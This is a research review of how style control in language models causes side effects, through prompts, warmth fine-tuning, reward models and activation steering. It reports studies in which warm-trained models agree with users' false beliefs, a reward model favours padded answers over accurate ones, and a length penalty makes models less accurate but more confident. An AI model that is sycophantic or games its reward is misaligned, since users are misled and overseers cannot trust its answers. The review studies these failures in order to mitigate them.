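Training on the whole error cut the error by 60 per cent, from 0.300 to 0.119, while mean orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The running text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but in the table that figure belongs to the best of 128 attempts.) The starting orthogonality is flattering because the untrained model returned 13 per cent of the passages word for word, which counts as no sideways movement. Its miscalibration of 0.986 was about what a model would score by doing nothing. The trained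 model stopped copying and made far more of the requested change, but about the same share of its movement was in directions that weren't requested.

In the third row, miscalibration fell but orthogonality more than doubled, which matters to anyone who trains a model only on a score for the target attribute. Hu and Li's review generator behaved the same way when they trained it only to get the sentiment right.

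Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two attributes more independent, because the gap between requests that follow the usual link and requests that go against it almost vanished. Their figures for mean orthogonality don't support the claim of greater independence very well.

| Request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| With the usual link | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Against the usual link | 0.330 | 0.317 |
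| Gap | 0.114 | 0.005 |

The gap closed mainly because results on the easy requests got worse. The hard requests improved by only 0.013, which is little sign that they became easier. Some of the decline on the easy requests may be an artefact, because a model that stops copying no longer gets the zero scores that copying produced.

Both models were asked to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal but easier to read. The untrained model wrote "The aforementioned incident transpired last night". It kept the sentences at about 22 words but raised the average word from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which raised the post from about grade 6 to grade 13 on the readability formula. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the sentences to 12.5 words, so the text stayed at about grade 6. A hospital that wants formal letters that patients can read easily could ask the model for short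 sentences directly.

In another example, the model had to make a news story about a talent-show judge much more informal. The trained model's version begins "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". Formality fell as requested, but the filler words lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, so the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. Few readers would find the new version nearly three grades harder, so some of the side effects the study counts come from how the formulas work.

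### Whether the model creates the link

If models only repeat links between styles from the text they learned from, the fix is to change that text, but if later training adds links, changing that training might remove them. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues examine where the links come from and suggest that they come at least partly from the model.

The researchers fitted a regression to all the rewrites from the experiment with 128 attempts, predicting each attribute of the output from the source passage and the instructions. Several attributes were positively correlated in the source passages, but many of these correlations became negative in the residuals, the part of the attributes that the regression failed to predict. The researchers infer that the model shifts the correlations in ways that neither the passages nor the instructions explain.

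The test is too weak to settle the question. It uses the passages to be rewritten as its comparison, not the model's training data, so it can't show whether the model learned the link from the billions of other sentences it was trained on. The regression probably also removes the effect in question. If it includes the requests for both attributes, as its description suggests, it attributes any extra formality caused by a request for harder text to that request and leaves it out of the residuals. The residuals then show only how the attributes vary when the model answers the same request repeatedly. A negative correlation there can arise simply because adding "like" and "you know" makes a sentence longer and less formal. It would be more useful to measure how much formality rises for each unit of difficulty requested, and compare that with ordinary text. The experiment also covers only one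 small model.

Comparing a chat model with its base model, the version trained only to predict text, gives better evidence. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) did this with trivial restrictions on wording, such as "Do not use any commas in your response". Judge models rated seven chat models' restricted answers 14 to 48 per cent less comprehensive than their unrestricted ones. One answer shrank from 685 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 297. The unrestricted answer won 77 to 100 per cent of the comparisons for chat models, but 45 to 59 per cent for base models, which is close to chance.

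The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to create a link between surface wording and thoroughness. However, base models are poor at following instructions, and a model that ignores the ban on commas would not be expected to write less, so the comparison is fair only if both kinds of model followed the ban about equally often. The link between formality and reading difficulty, by contrast, exists in human text, and a model could easily have learned it there. Most likely both assistant training and human text contribute to these links, in proportions that differ from one pair of attributes to another.

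### Twelve styles in chat messages

Chatbot developers usually write a style instruction such as "be friendly" once, and it applies to every conversation. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, surveyed 127 research papers on conversational agents to find which style words people use, and chose twelve: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. Of the 342 agents in those papers, 52 per cent had only one style word in the prompt, leaving every other style to the model.

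The researchers then took the opening messages of 200 conversations, half of them requests to a chatbot and half everyday small talk. For each opening, a model wrote five replies in each of the twelve styles and one neutral reply with no style in the prompt. That makes 61 replies per opening and 12,200 in all, which matches the stated size of their dataset, CASSE. They used three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, so the stated size seems to cover only one model's replies.

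A judge model compared each styled reply with the neutral one and chose which was more expert, more polite and so on. If it chose the styled reply 50% of the time, the instruction had no effect on that style. The results form a cross-effect matrix, a table of how much changing each style changes every other. These are some of its entries, averaged over the models and both kinds of conversation.

| Style in the prompt | Style judged | Wins against the neutral reply |
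|---|---|---|
| Concise | Expert | 25.6% |
| Concise | Helpful | 23.2% |
| Efficient | Helpful | 33.8% |
| Expert | Efficient | 66.0% |
| Efficient | Expert | 34.6% |
| Impartial | Empathetic | 40.1% |
| Empathetic | Impartial | 57.6% |

(For "efficient" judged on expertise, the paper also gives 37.8 per cent in another place.)

Prompting for conciseness made replies seem less expert about three-quarters of the time. Win rates measure how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. The rate would be zero if every concise reply seemed very slightly less expert, and 25 per cent if a quarter seemed much more expert and the rest slightly less.

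Some effects depend on direction. For example, asking for expertise makes replies seem more efficient, but asking for efficiency makes them seem less expert. A correlation in the training data can't produce this by itself, because if expert texts are efficient more often than average, efficient texts must also be expert more often than average. The most likely explanation is that "efficient" means different things in the prompt and in the question to the judge. In the prompt it seems to mean "write less", since replies to the "efficient" prompt were the longer ones only 20.9 per cent of the time. In the question to the judge it seems to mean "wastes no words", which can be true of a long expert reply. Cho and colleagues make a similar point, noting that replies to the "expert" prompt were usually judged more efficient, but were judged more concise only 42.5 per cent of the time. In practice,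 "use no more than three sentences" is safer than "be efficient" because it is less ambiguous.

#### Length and the judge

Reply length is related to the results across the whole matrix. The prompts "engaging" and "outgoing" produced the longer reply more than 70 per cent of the time, and longer replies tended to be rated friendlier and more empathetic. The loss of expertise might therefore come from real cuts in content, or from a judge that rates longer replies as more expert even when they show no more knowledge.

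The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model, and it had to choose a winner even when two replies were equally expert, so any bias toward longer text decides those cases. Soumik found, using padded answers, that judges differ in this bias. Qwen3-8B was also one of the tested models, but this is less of a problem than it looks because both replies in a pair came from the same model. No real users rated the replies, a limitation that Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

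Other studies suggest that some of the loss is real. In a study by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, ten people with scientific training rated answers without knowing which had been restricted. Coverage, correctness and helpfulness fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as readability and concision. In a separate count, the restricted answers kept only about half the factual claims of the originals. The restrictions concerned commas and common words, not brevity, so the shortening was a side effect. When the prompt asks for brevity, the damage may be milder. *BenchOverflow* (2026) reports that a reminder to be concise moved some models' answers from "perfect" to "partial", mostly by trimming supporting detail, and seldom left the question unanswered.

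The same request also affects models differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), one instruction to be brief shortened large models' answers by 60 per cent and small models' by only 15. Any side effect that comes from length will therefore vary between models too. To test whether length alone explains a loss of expertise, someone could compare each concise reply with a neutral reply cut to the same length. If the concise reply were still rated less expert, length alone could not be the reason.

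A simple way to protect an answer's content is to have the model write it first and restyle it afterwards. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had three models answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without the word "the". Two of the models kept 91 to 96 per cent of the original length, compared with about half when the restriction was in the first request. The third kept 59 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. The test used only ten questions and measured only length. Rewriting also requires a second call to the model, and it doesn't help when the goal is a short answer.

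### Asking for both styles

If asking a chatbot to be concise makes it seem less expert, one fix is to ask for a reply that is both concise and expert. Cho and colleagues tried this on five pairs of styles. They also tried activation steering, where they put "concise" in the prompt and added a steering vector for "expert" to the model's activations. In each cell of the table, the first number is the win rate for the requested style and the second is the win rate for the style it had suppressed.

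| Requested and suppressed style | First style only | Both in the prompt | Steering vector for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert (Llama 3) | 0.81, 0.28 | 0.48, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.66 |
| Efficient, helpful (Llama 3) | 0.53, 0.29 | 0.39, 0.95 | 0.32, 0.94 |
| Curious, empathetic (Llama 3) | 0.82, 0.44 | 0.93, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.82 |
| Engaging, impartial (Qwen3) | 0.98, 0.30 | 0.99, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.47 |
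| Polite, efficient (Qwen3) | 0.70, 0.44 | 0.98, 0.64 | 0.96, 0.46 |

For the first pair, the fix restored expertise but lowered conciseness from 0.81 to 0.48. Asking for "expert" alone gave almost exactly the same result, 0.48 for conciseness and 0.71 for expertise, so the word "concise" apparently had no effect once the prompt contained "expert". Reversing the order of the two words didn't remove the problem.

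When Cho and colleagues prompted for both a requested style and the style it had suppressed, the suppressed style improved without weakening the requested one in three of five pairs. In two of those three, the requested style improved too. In the remaining two pairs, restoring the suppressed style damaged the requested one, and Cho and colleagues conclude that this happens often. Adding a second style word to the prompt is therefore worth trying before more elaborate methods, provided someone measures both styles afterwards.

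The table shows little about ordinary pairs, because the researchers picked pairs in which the first style strongly and unexpectedly suppressed the second. Picking low scores also exaggerates the problem a little, because some scores are low partly by luck, and the researchers seem to have chosen the pairs using the same conversations they later tested. The test set was small, with 40 conversations for three of the pairs and 20 for the two that used only small talk.

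The prompts may also be flawed. According to the appendix, the prompts in these tests began with "You are a helpful assistant", a phrase missing from the original prompts. If the appendix is right, this phrase would help explain why helpfulness in the second row was unexpectedly high, at 0.95 with both words and 0.94 with the vector, when asking for "helpful" alone had produced only 0.60.

The researchers also chose where in the model to add each vector by how strongly it raised the suppressed style, without checking its effect on the requested style. A method tuned this way will tend to raise the suppressed style too much, so the last column doesn't show the best results steering can achieve.

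#### Setting two styles at once

Some users want a particular amount of each style. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters for texts at five levels of a style, from none to the maximum. GPT-4.1 ranked the texts, and the researchers computed the rank correlation between the requested and achieved levels, where 1 is perfect control. They tested one style alone, then with a second style held at a fixed level, and then with the second style's level set at random. The table gives their results for clarity and politeness in short stories.

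| | Style alone | Second style fixed | Second style random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Politeness, Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Clarity, Qwen3 14B | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Clarity, Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Labroo and colleagues take the declines as evidence that the styles are entangled. The middle column suggests another cause as well. When every prompt asks for the same level of politeness, changes in politeness can't disturb clarity, yet Gemma's control of clarity still falls from 0.92 to 0.35. A second instruction seems to weaken the first, much as "expert" weakened "concise". Varying the second style accounts for only the further fall to 0.29. For Gemma's politeness, the two falls are about equal. This comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because a high fixed level of one style may also leave less room for the other.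 But it suggests that a prompt asking for two styles can fail even when the styles have little to do with each other.

*From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, also describes controlling several styles by prompt alone as difficult and little studied. It suggests combining prompts with other methods, such as guiding the model while it writes.

### How far this applies to newer models

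GPT-5-mini, from 2025, was the newest of the three models that Cho and colleagues tested. It showed only weak effects of one style on another in the requests to a chatbot, while Qwen3-8B showed strong effects in both kinds of conversation. One model is weak evidence that better models have fewer side effects, and the other studies don't show a steady improvement. Chang and colleagues found that larger and newer models got the amount of change right more often but were hardly better at leaving other attributes alone. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more comprehensiveness under their restrictions than the 8-billion-parameter one, 35 per cent against 26. Nobody seems to have published comparable tests of the strongest models of late 2026.

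The direction of a side effect can change from model to model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested whether giving a model an agreeable personality makes it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse whatever the user says. The effect was notably strong in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but absent or reversed in some other models. The direction can also change with the kind of conversation. On Llama 3, the instruction "be impartial" raised the scores for most other styles in requests to a chatbot but lowered them in small talk. A cross-effect matrix for one model and one kind of conversation is therefore a poor guide to other models or conversations, and a team that changes its model should repeat the measurement with its own prompts.

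## Fine-tuning a chat model for a tone

A company that wants the same tone in every conversation can fine-tune a chat model by training it further on example replies in that tone. Like a generator trained on labelled text, the model also picks up whatever else the examples share. Suppose a shop trains a model on the 2,000 support replies that its customers rated highest. The replies are friendly, but most of them also grant a refund, because customers give high ratings when they get their money back. The model will learn to be friendly and probably also to promise refunds.

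A model can learn a habit that appears in only some of its training examples. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent.

The most serious side effect of training for a friendly tone may be a loss of accuracy. People often soften the truth to be kind, and a model trained on their writing may have learned to do the same. But a reply such as "I'm sorry you've had such an awful week, but the Earth isn't flat" is both warm and correct.

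### The warmth study

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. They then prompted GPT-4o to make each reply warmer by adding empathy, reassurance, informal wording and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping all the facts. The paper's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the prompt. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals, then fine-tuned the models on the full set.

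The researchers tested each model before and after warm training with questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. These averages are well below the increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

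The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" or "I think the Earth is flat".

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60 per cent, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models made more errors even when the user expressed no belief. That gap was 6.8 points in the comparison that included beliefs, so only about 4 of the 11 points for false beliefs come from extra agreement with the user.

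Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, against 877 for the originals), but adjusting for length only reduces the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. They did about as well as the originals on maths problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only these standard tests would have noticed almost no change.

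As the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations didn't by itself damage those three models. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and a concise style could plausibly help with factual questions.

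### Does warmth cause the errors?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the study needed a neutral control with unaltered replies. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on three versions of it. One version kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one matched the tone to the task, for example direct for maths and warm for emotional support. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, in percentage points.

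| Model | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 9.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

Training on the original replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the models, and training on the warm replies lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions, not warmth.

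That explanation is good for small models but doubtful for large ones. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models of 32 billion parameters or more, and the one small Llama in their study was the only model to lose general knowledge. Small models may simply forget more during fine-tuning. The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for two of the three benchmarks and exact matching for the other, so a model could lose marks for answering in the wrong format. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would settle the matter, but neither team did this.

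Shi and colleagues' results with prompts also suggest that warmth affects accuracy. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the warmth instructions from the earlier study, its TriviaQA score fell from 0.732 to 0.620. This involved no training, so a mismatch in training data can't explain the drop. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that a warm prompt alone reduced accuracy, though less consistently than training did. But GPT-4o-mini could be warm without losing accuracy when the instruction made clear where warmth belonged. A prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts produced its best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts tested.

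Replies can differ in conclusion without differing in warmth. *FIGS* (2026) contains 50 pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, but one reply reaches the justified conclusion and the other just agrees with the user. An existing sycophancy scorer flagged some warm replies that *FIGS*'s own judge did not, so a careless measure can count warmth as sycophancy. The warmth study's main results avoid this problem because they count wrong answers.

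How the examples were made also seems to matter. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from the training portions of benchmarks similar to their tests. Warm training on this set lowered scores on the same three tests by only about half a point, although practice on similar questions could have hidden some damage. Honesty fell more. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm versions' scores fell from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen and from 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek. With tone matched to the task, the scores were 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62. The test has only 125 questions, and in the ShareGPT experiment the warm versions were, oddly, more honest than those trained on the original replies.

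Warmth therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate, but training or instructing a model to be warm in every reply often does. The most likely reason is that models have learned from people to associate disagreement with unkindness, and rewriting every reply to be more validating strengthens that association without giving the model examples of kind disagreement.

### How preference training rewards length

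Developers often follow fine-tuning with preference training, in which the chat model learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from raters' choices and usually assumes that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. In 80 of the pairs, the more accurate answer is also longer, because people who know more about a subject tend to write more. The reward model can easily measure length, but its judgments of factual accuracy are right only 60 per cent of the time.

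| | Check favours longer answer | Check favours shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters chose longer answer | 48 | 32 |
| Raters chose shorter answer | 8 | 12 |

In both columns, the longer answer is more likely to be the one raters preferred, so the reward model scores it higher in all 100 pairs, even when its own check favours the other. The rewards that best fit these counts are 1.39 for being longer (the logarithm of 80/20) and 0.41 for passing the check (the logarithm of 60/40). Length therefore adds more than three times as much to the reward as apparent accuracy, although no rater cared about length. Although the reward model agrees with the raters 80 per cent of the time, a chat model trained on its scores will learn to pad its answers, because padding is easier than getting the facts right.

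Training can reward agreement in the same way. Raters who don't know the right answer may prefer a response that matches what they already think, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this preference as a possible source of the link between warmth and error.

In real data, the stylistic cue that predicts the preferred answer depends on the kind of question. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched a preference benchmark for such shortcuts. Among its safety questions, answers with a certain apologetic refusal had 161 times the odds of being preferred. In another part of the benchmark, length and heavy formatting predicted rejection. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models can also exaggerate a slight preference in the data. When judge models replace human raters, their own bias towards length adds to the problem.

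### Persona vectors

Nobody can read through thousands of examples and list every habit they share. Persona vectors, which researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic helped to introduce in 2025, offer a way to test for particular habits before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to compute one. The model answers a set of questions while prompted to show the trait, and again while prompted to show its opposite. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies:

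v = h̄_trait − h̄_opposite

To predict what a training set will do, one compares the activations for its replies with those for the model's own replies to the same questions:

predicted shift = average of (h_training − h_own) · v / ‖v‖

A large positive value for sycophancy means the model will probably become more sycophantic. The same calculation on single examples shows which ones to remove. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that this method worked better for reducing sycophancy than influence functions, an older way of estimating how much each example affects a model's behaviour. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar measurement at every checkpoint, so a developer can see a trait growing before training ends. Both methods detect only traits for which somebody has made a vector.

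The vectors can also limit a shift through preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the model's weights towards it less. This seems to do less damage than steering a finished model while it writes. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 new facts while trying to keep it from inventing others. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the new facts from 6 to 93 per cent. Preventative steering strong enough to return invention to its original level reduced that to 79 per cent, while steering the finished model reduced it to 37 per cent. Preventative steering also left the MMLU score intact.

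The side effects can be worse when the unwanted trait comes with a wanted style. Grant and colleagues trained a model on malicious replies written entirely in capitals, hoping to keep the capitals and block the malice. Ordinary training gave a malice score of 92 out of 100 and 99 per cent capitals. Preventative steering reduced the malice score to 38 and the capitals to 51 per cent, and stronger steering blocked nearly all the malice and most of the capitals. Inoculation prompting, the method from Tan and colleagues, gave similar results, with a malice score of 32 and 55 per cent capitals. A company that used either method to train for warmth without sycophancy might lose much of the warmth.

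Preventative steering can change how often a model refuses requests much more than it changes the trait it is meant to suppress. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on replies full of invented facts while steering them against invention. Even at the strongest setting, the models' score for invention stayed at 70 per cent or above. Yet the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 61 to 22 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91 to 6 per cent for the largest model.

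That side effect is welcome and may partly undo damage from the training data, which seem to have weakened refusals. But steering against sycophancy raised the same figure for Llama from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the researchers changed the steering strength, so a stable MMLU score doesn't show that other behaviour is unchanged. Tang and colleagues steered a single layer of each model, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may be why the suppression was so much weaker.

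### Comparing the remedies

The other remedies change the training data or the reward.

| Remedy | What it needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering examples | A score that finds the examples responsible | The trait survives large removals |
| Rewriting examples | A rewriting model, and people to check its work | The tone fades, or the new examples share another habit |
| Matching pairs | Preference pairs in which the unwanted attribute doesn't predict the choice | The reward model predicts raters less well, or relies on another cue |
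| Penalising length | A suitable penalty, and tests of the trained model's own answers | Answers get shorter but also less accurate or overconfident |

**Filtering** works best when a few examples cause the unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a filtering method that had earlier removed 63 per cent of a different unwanted behaviour by dropping 30,000 preference pairs. Dropping 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, which suggests that many pairs each contributed a little. In the shop's case, filtering out replies with refunds would also leave few highly rated replies to learn from.

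Rewriting can supply the missing examples. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ShareGPT conversations so that the user was blunt and sceptical and the assistant stayed warm and calm without endorsing harmful ideas. Four small models trained on these conversations complied with harmful requests less often than the original models and also sounded warmer. Rewriting only the users' messages made the models safer but not warmer. The measure of harm counted any reply without refusal wording as harmful, so some of the improvement may come from the models apologising more often. The study also didn't test whether the models would correct a sad user's false belief, a test the warmth study suggests.

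Shi and colleagues' task-matched training, which included firm replies to users' opinions, raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent. The model still went along with the user about 90 per cent of the time. A modest number of good examples may not overcome a tendency the model already has.

**Matching pairs** directly removes the reward for length. In the invented preference data, adding 60 pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate would give 80 pairs of each kind, and the reward for length would drop to zero. The reward model would then have only its unreliable check of the facts, so its agreement with raters would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. The lower figure better reflects how well the model checks facts, and only a better check would raise it without bringing the shortcut back. Collecting matched pairs also takes work. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026)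 instead trains on ties, pairs in which neither answer is better, and selects those that most reduce reliance on the unwanted cue.

**Penalising length** is the cheapest remedy, because it only requires subtracting something from the reward for each extra word. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this way, with the reward

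r_new = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

As the length penalty λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. MMLU scores didn't change. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. Removing hedges shortens an answer, which reduces the penalty, and it also raises the reward because reward models tend to score the absence of hedges as confidence.

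Length is also linked to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although their experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

More precise corrections can fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a correction for length on a benchmark that was not used to develop it. For one reward model, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

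Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct reward models and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can show this in general, because a model trained with the corrected reward will write different answers. To find out, a developer has to train a model with that reward, or at least use the reward to choose among several new answers, and then measure accuracy, confidence, sycophancy and length together. For a model trained to be warm, the test questions should include some from sad users who are wrong.

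## Steering a model through its internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes, leaving its weights and prompt unchanged. A developer can make the style stronger or weaker by changing one number, and setting that number to zero restores the original model. The method requires access to the activations, so in practice people use it on open-weight models or on their own models.

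Steering also allows a simple correction for side effects, though most of them remain after it. If politeness is one direction in the activations and positivity is another, someone can measure how much the two overlap and subtract the overlap.

### Computing and adding a vector

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, it passes a list of several thousand numbers up the stack, and each layer computes an output from the list and adds it to the list. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final list. A steering vector is a list of the same length that someone adds to the model's list at one of the layers.

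*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method to compute a steering vector. For politeness, this would start with about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing politeness and the other suppressing it. The model reads both prompts, and the researcher records the activations at the last token in one of the middle layers. As with persona vectors, the steering vector v is the average difference between the two sets of activations, here scaled to length 1.

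Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair, such as topic, but keeps those that recur. If the polite prompts are usually warmer too, the vector will also contain warmth. So "Could you send the data?" and "Send the data" would make a better pair than a thank-you and an insult.

While the model writes, each activation h at the chosen layer becomes

h′ = h + α n v

where n is the usual length of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength. With α = 0.02, the push is 2 per cent of the usual length. Ong and colleagues looked for the strongest setting at which the text stayed coherent. It was between 0.008 and 0.1 for two Gemma models and between 0.3 and 0.8 for a Qwen model, so a strength that works on one model means little on another.

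Some styles barely respond to steering at any strength. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits. In one model, steering toward "impolite" raised the average score for that trait by 41 points, but steering toward "respectful" lowered its score by about 2. A chat model is already respectful, so there is little left to add. The traits that responded most were often exaggerated, such as "hyperbolic". *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that judge models may make steering look more effective than it is, because a caricature is easier to detect than a subtle, realistic version of a trait.

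### Subtracting the overlap

Suppose the politeness vector p and the positivity vector q both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4. Adding 5p to the activations then also moves them 5 × 0.4 = 2 along q, even if the goal was only to change politeness.

To remove this, subtract from p the part that lies along q:

p′ = p − 0.4q

The new vector has no component along q, since 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. It also contains less politeness. Since 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, a push of 5p′ moves the activations only 4.2 along p. To move them the full 5, the push has to be about 9 per cent longer than the original. If the cosine were 0.9 instead of 0.4, the push would have to be 2.3 times as long as the original, and long pushes produce garbled text.

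The calculation holds only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers were trained on text in which polite people are often positive, and one of them may add positivity whenever it detects politeness. If it adds 0.3 units for each unit of politeness, the push of 4.2 units brings back about 1.3 units of positivity, well over half of what the subtraction removed. The words already generated also affect the tone, because once the model has written "Thank you so much", it has to continue a warm sentence, whatever the vector contained.

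### Personality vectors at right angles

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested whether subtraction works in practice. The researchers made vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and used them to steer two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Ministral, toward more or less of each trait. The models answered a personality questionnaire in interview form, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5.

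The researchers tested the original vectors and five methods of reducing their overlap. The strictest method adjusts all five vectors together until each is at right angles to the others. The table summarises Llama's results with those vectors. Each change is the score when the model is steered up minus the score when it is steered down, so the largest possible value is 4. The averages in the last column ignore the sign.

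| Steered trait | Intended change | Largest side effect | Average side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 3.00 (extraversion), −3.00 (neuroticism) | 2.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.89 | 2.56 (agreeableness) | 1.78 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −2.50 (neuroticism) | 1.50 |
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | −3.11 (neuroticism) | 2.81 |
| Neuroticism | 3.25 | −3.13 (agreeableness) | 2.16 |

Subtracting the overlap between the vectors reduced the largest side effect, averaged over the five traits, by only 7 per cent on Llama (from 3.08 to 2.86) and 15 per cent on Ministral (from 2.62 to 2.24). The intended effects stayed about the same. Even with no overlap left, steering for openness still changed extraversion slightly more than openness.

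The true benefit may be larger than measured, because the steering was very strong. Many scores moved 3 points out of a possible 4, and once a side effect has pushed a score to the end of the scale, the effect can shrink a good deal without changing the score. A test at half the strength would measure the benefit more accurately.

The scoring is also doubtful. In the full results, steering changes every score by a multiple of a tenth for openness, a ninth for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and an eighth for the other two traits. These fractions match the number of questions about each trait in the standard 44-question inventory. So it looks as if the results for each vector come from eight to ten answers, all to questions about the steered trait. If so, GPT-4o-mini had to score a model's extraversion, for example, from its answers about imagination, which makes a halo effect very likely.

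One method that looks less strict gave a more promising result on Llama. It subtracts overlaps one vector at a time, so its output depends on the order of the vectors. Bhandari and colleagues dismiss it because it destroyed the meaning of some vectors, and two did end up pointing backwards. But for agreeableness, it cut the average side effect from the 2.8 points in the table to 1.1, while the intended effect fell only from 3.67 to 2.67. The same method made little difference to agreeableness on Ministral, and with so few questions, the Llama result may have been luck.

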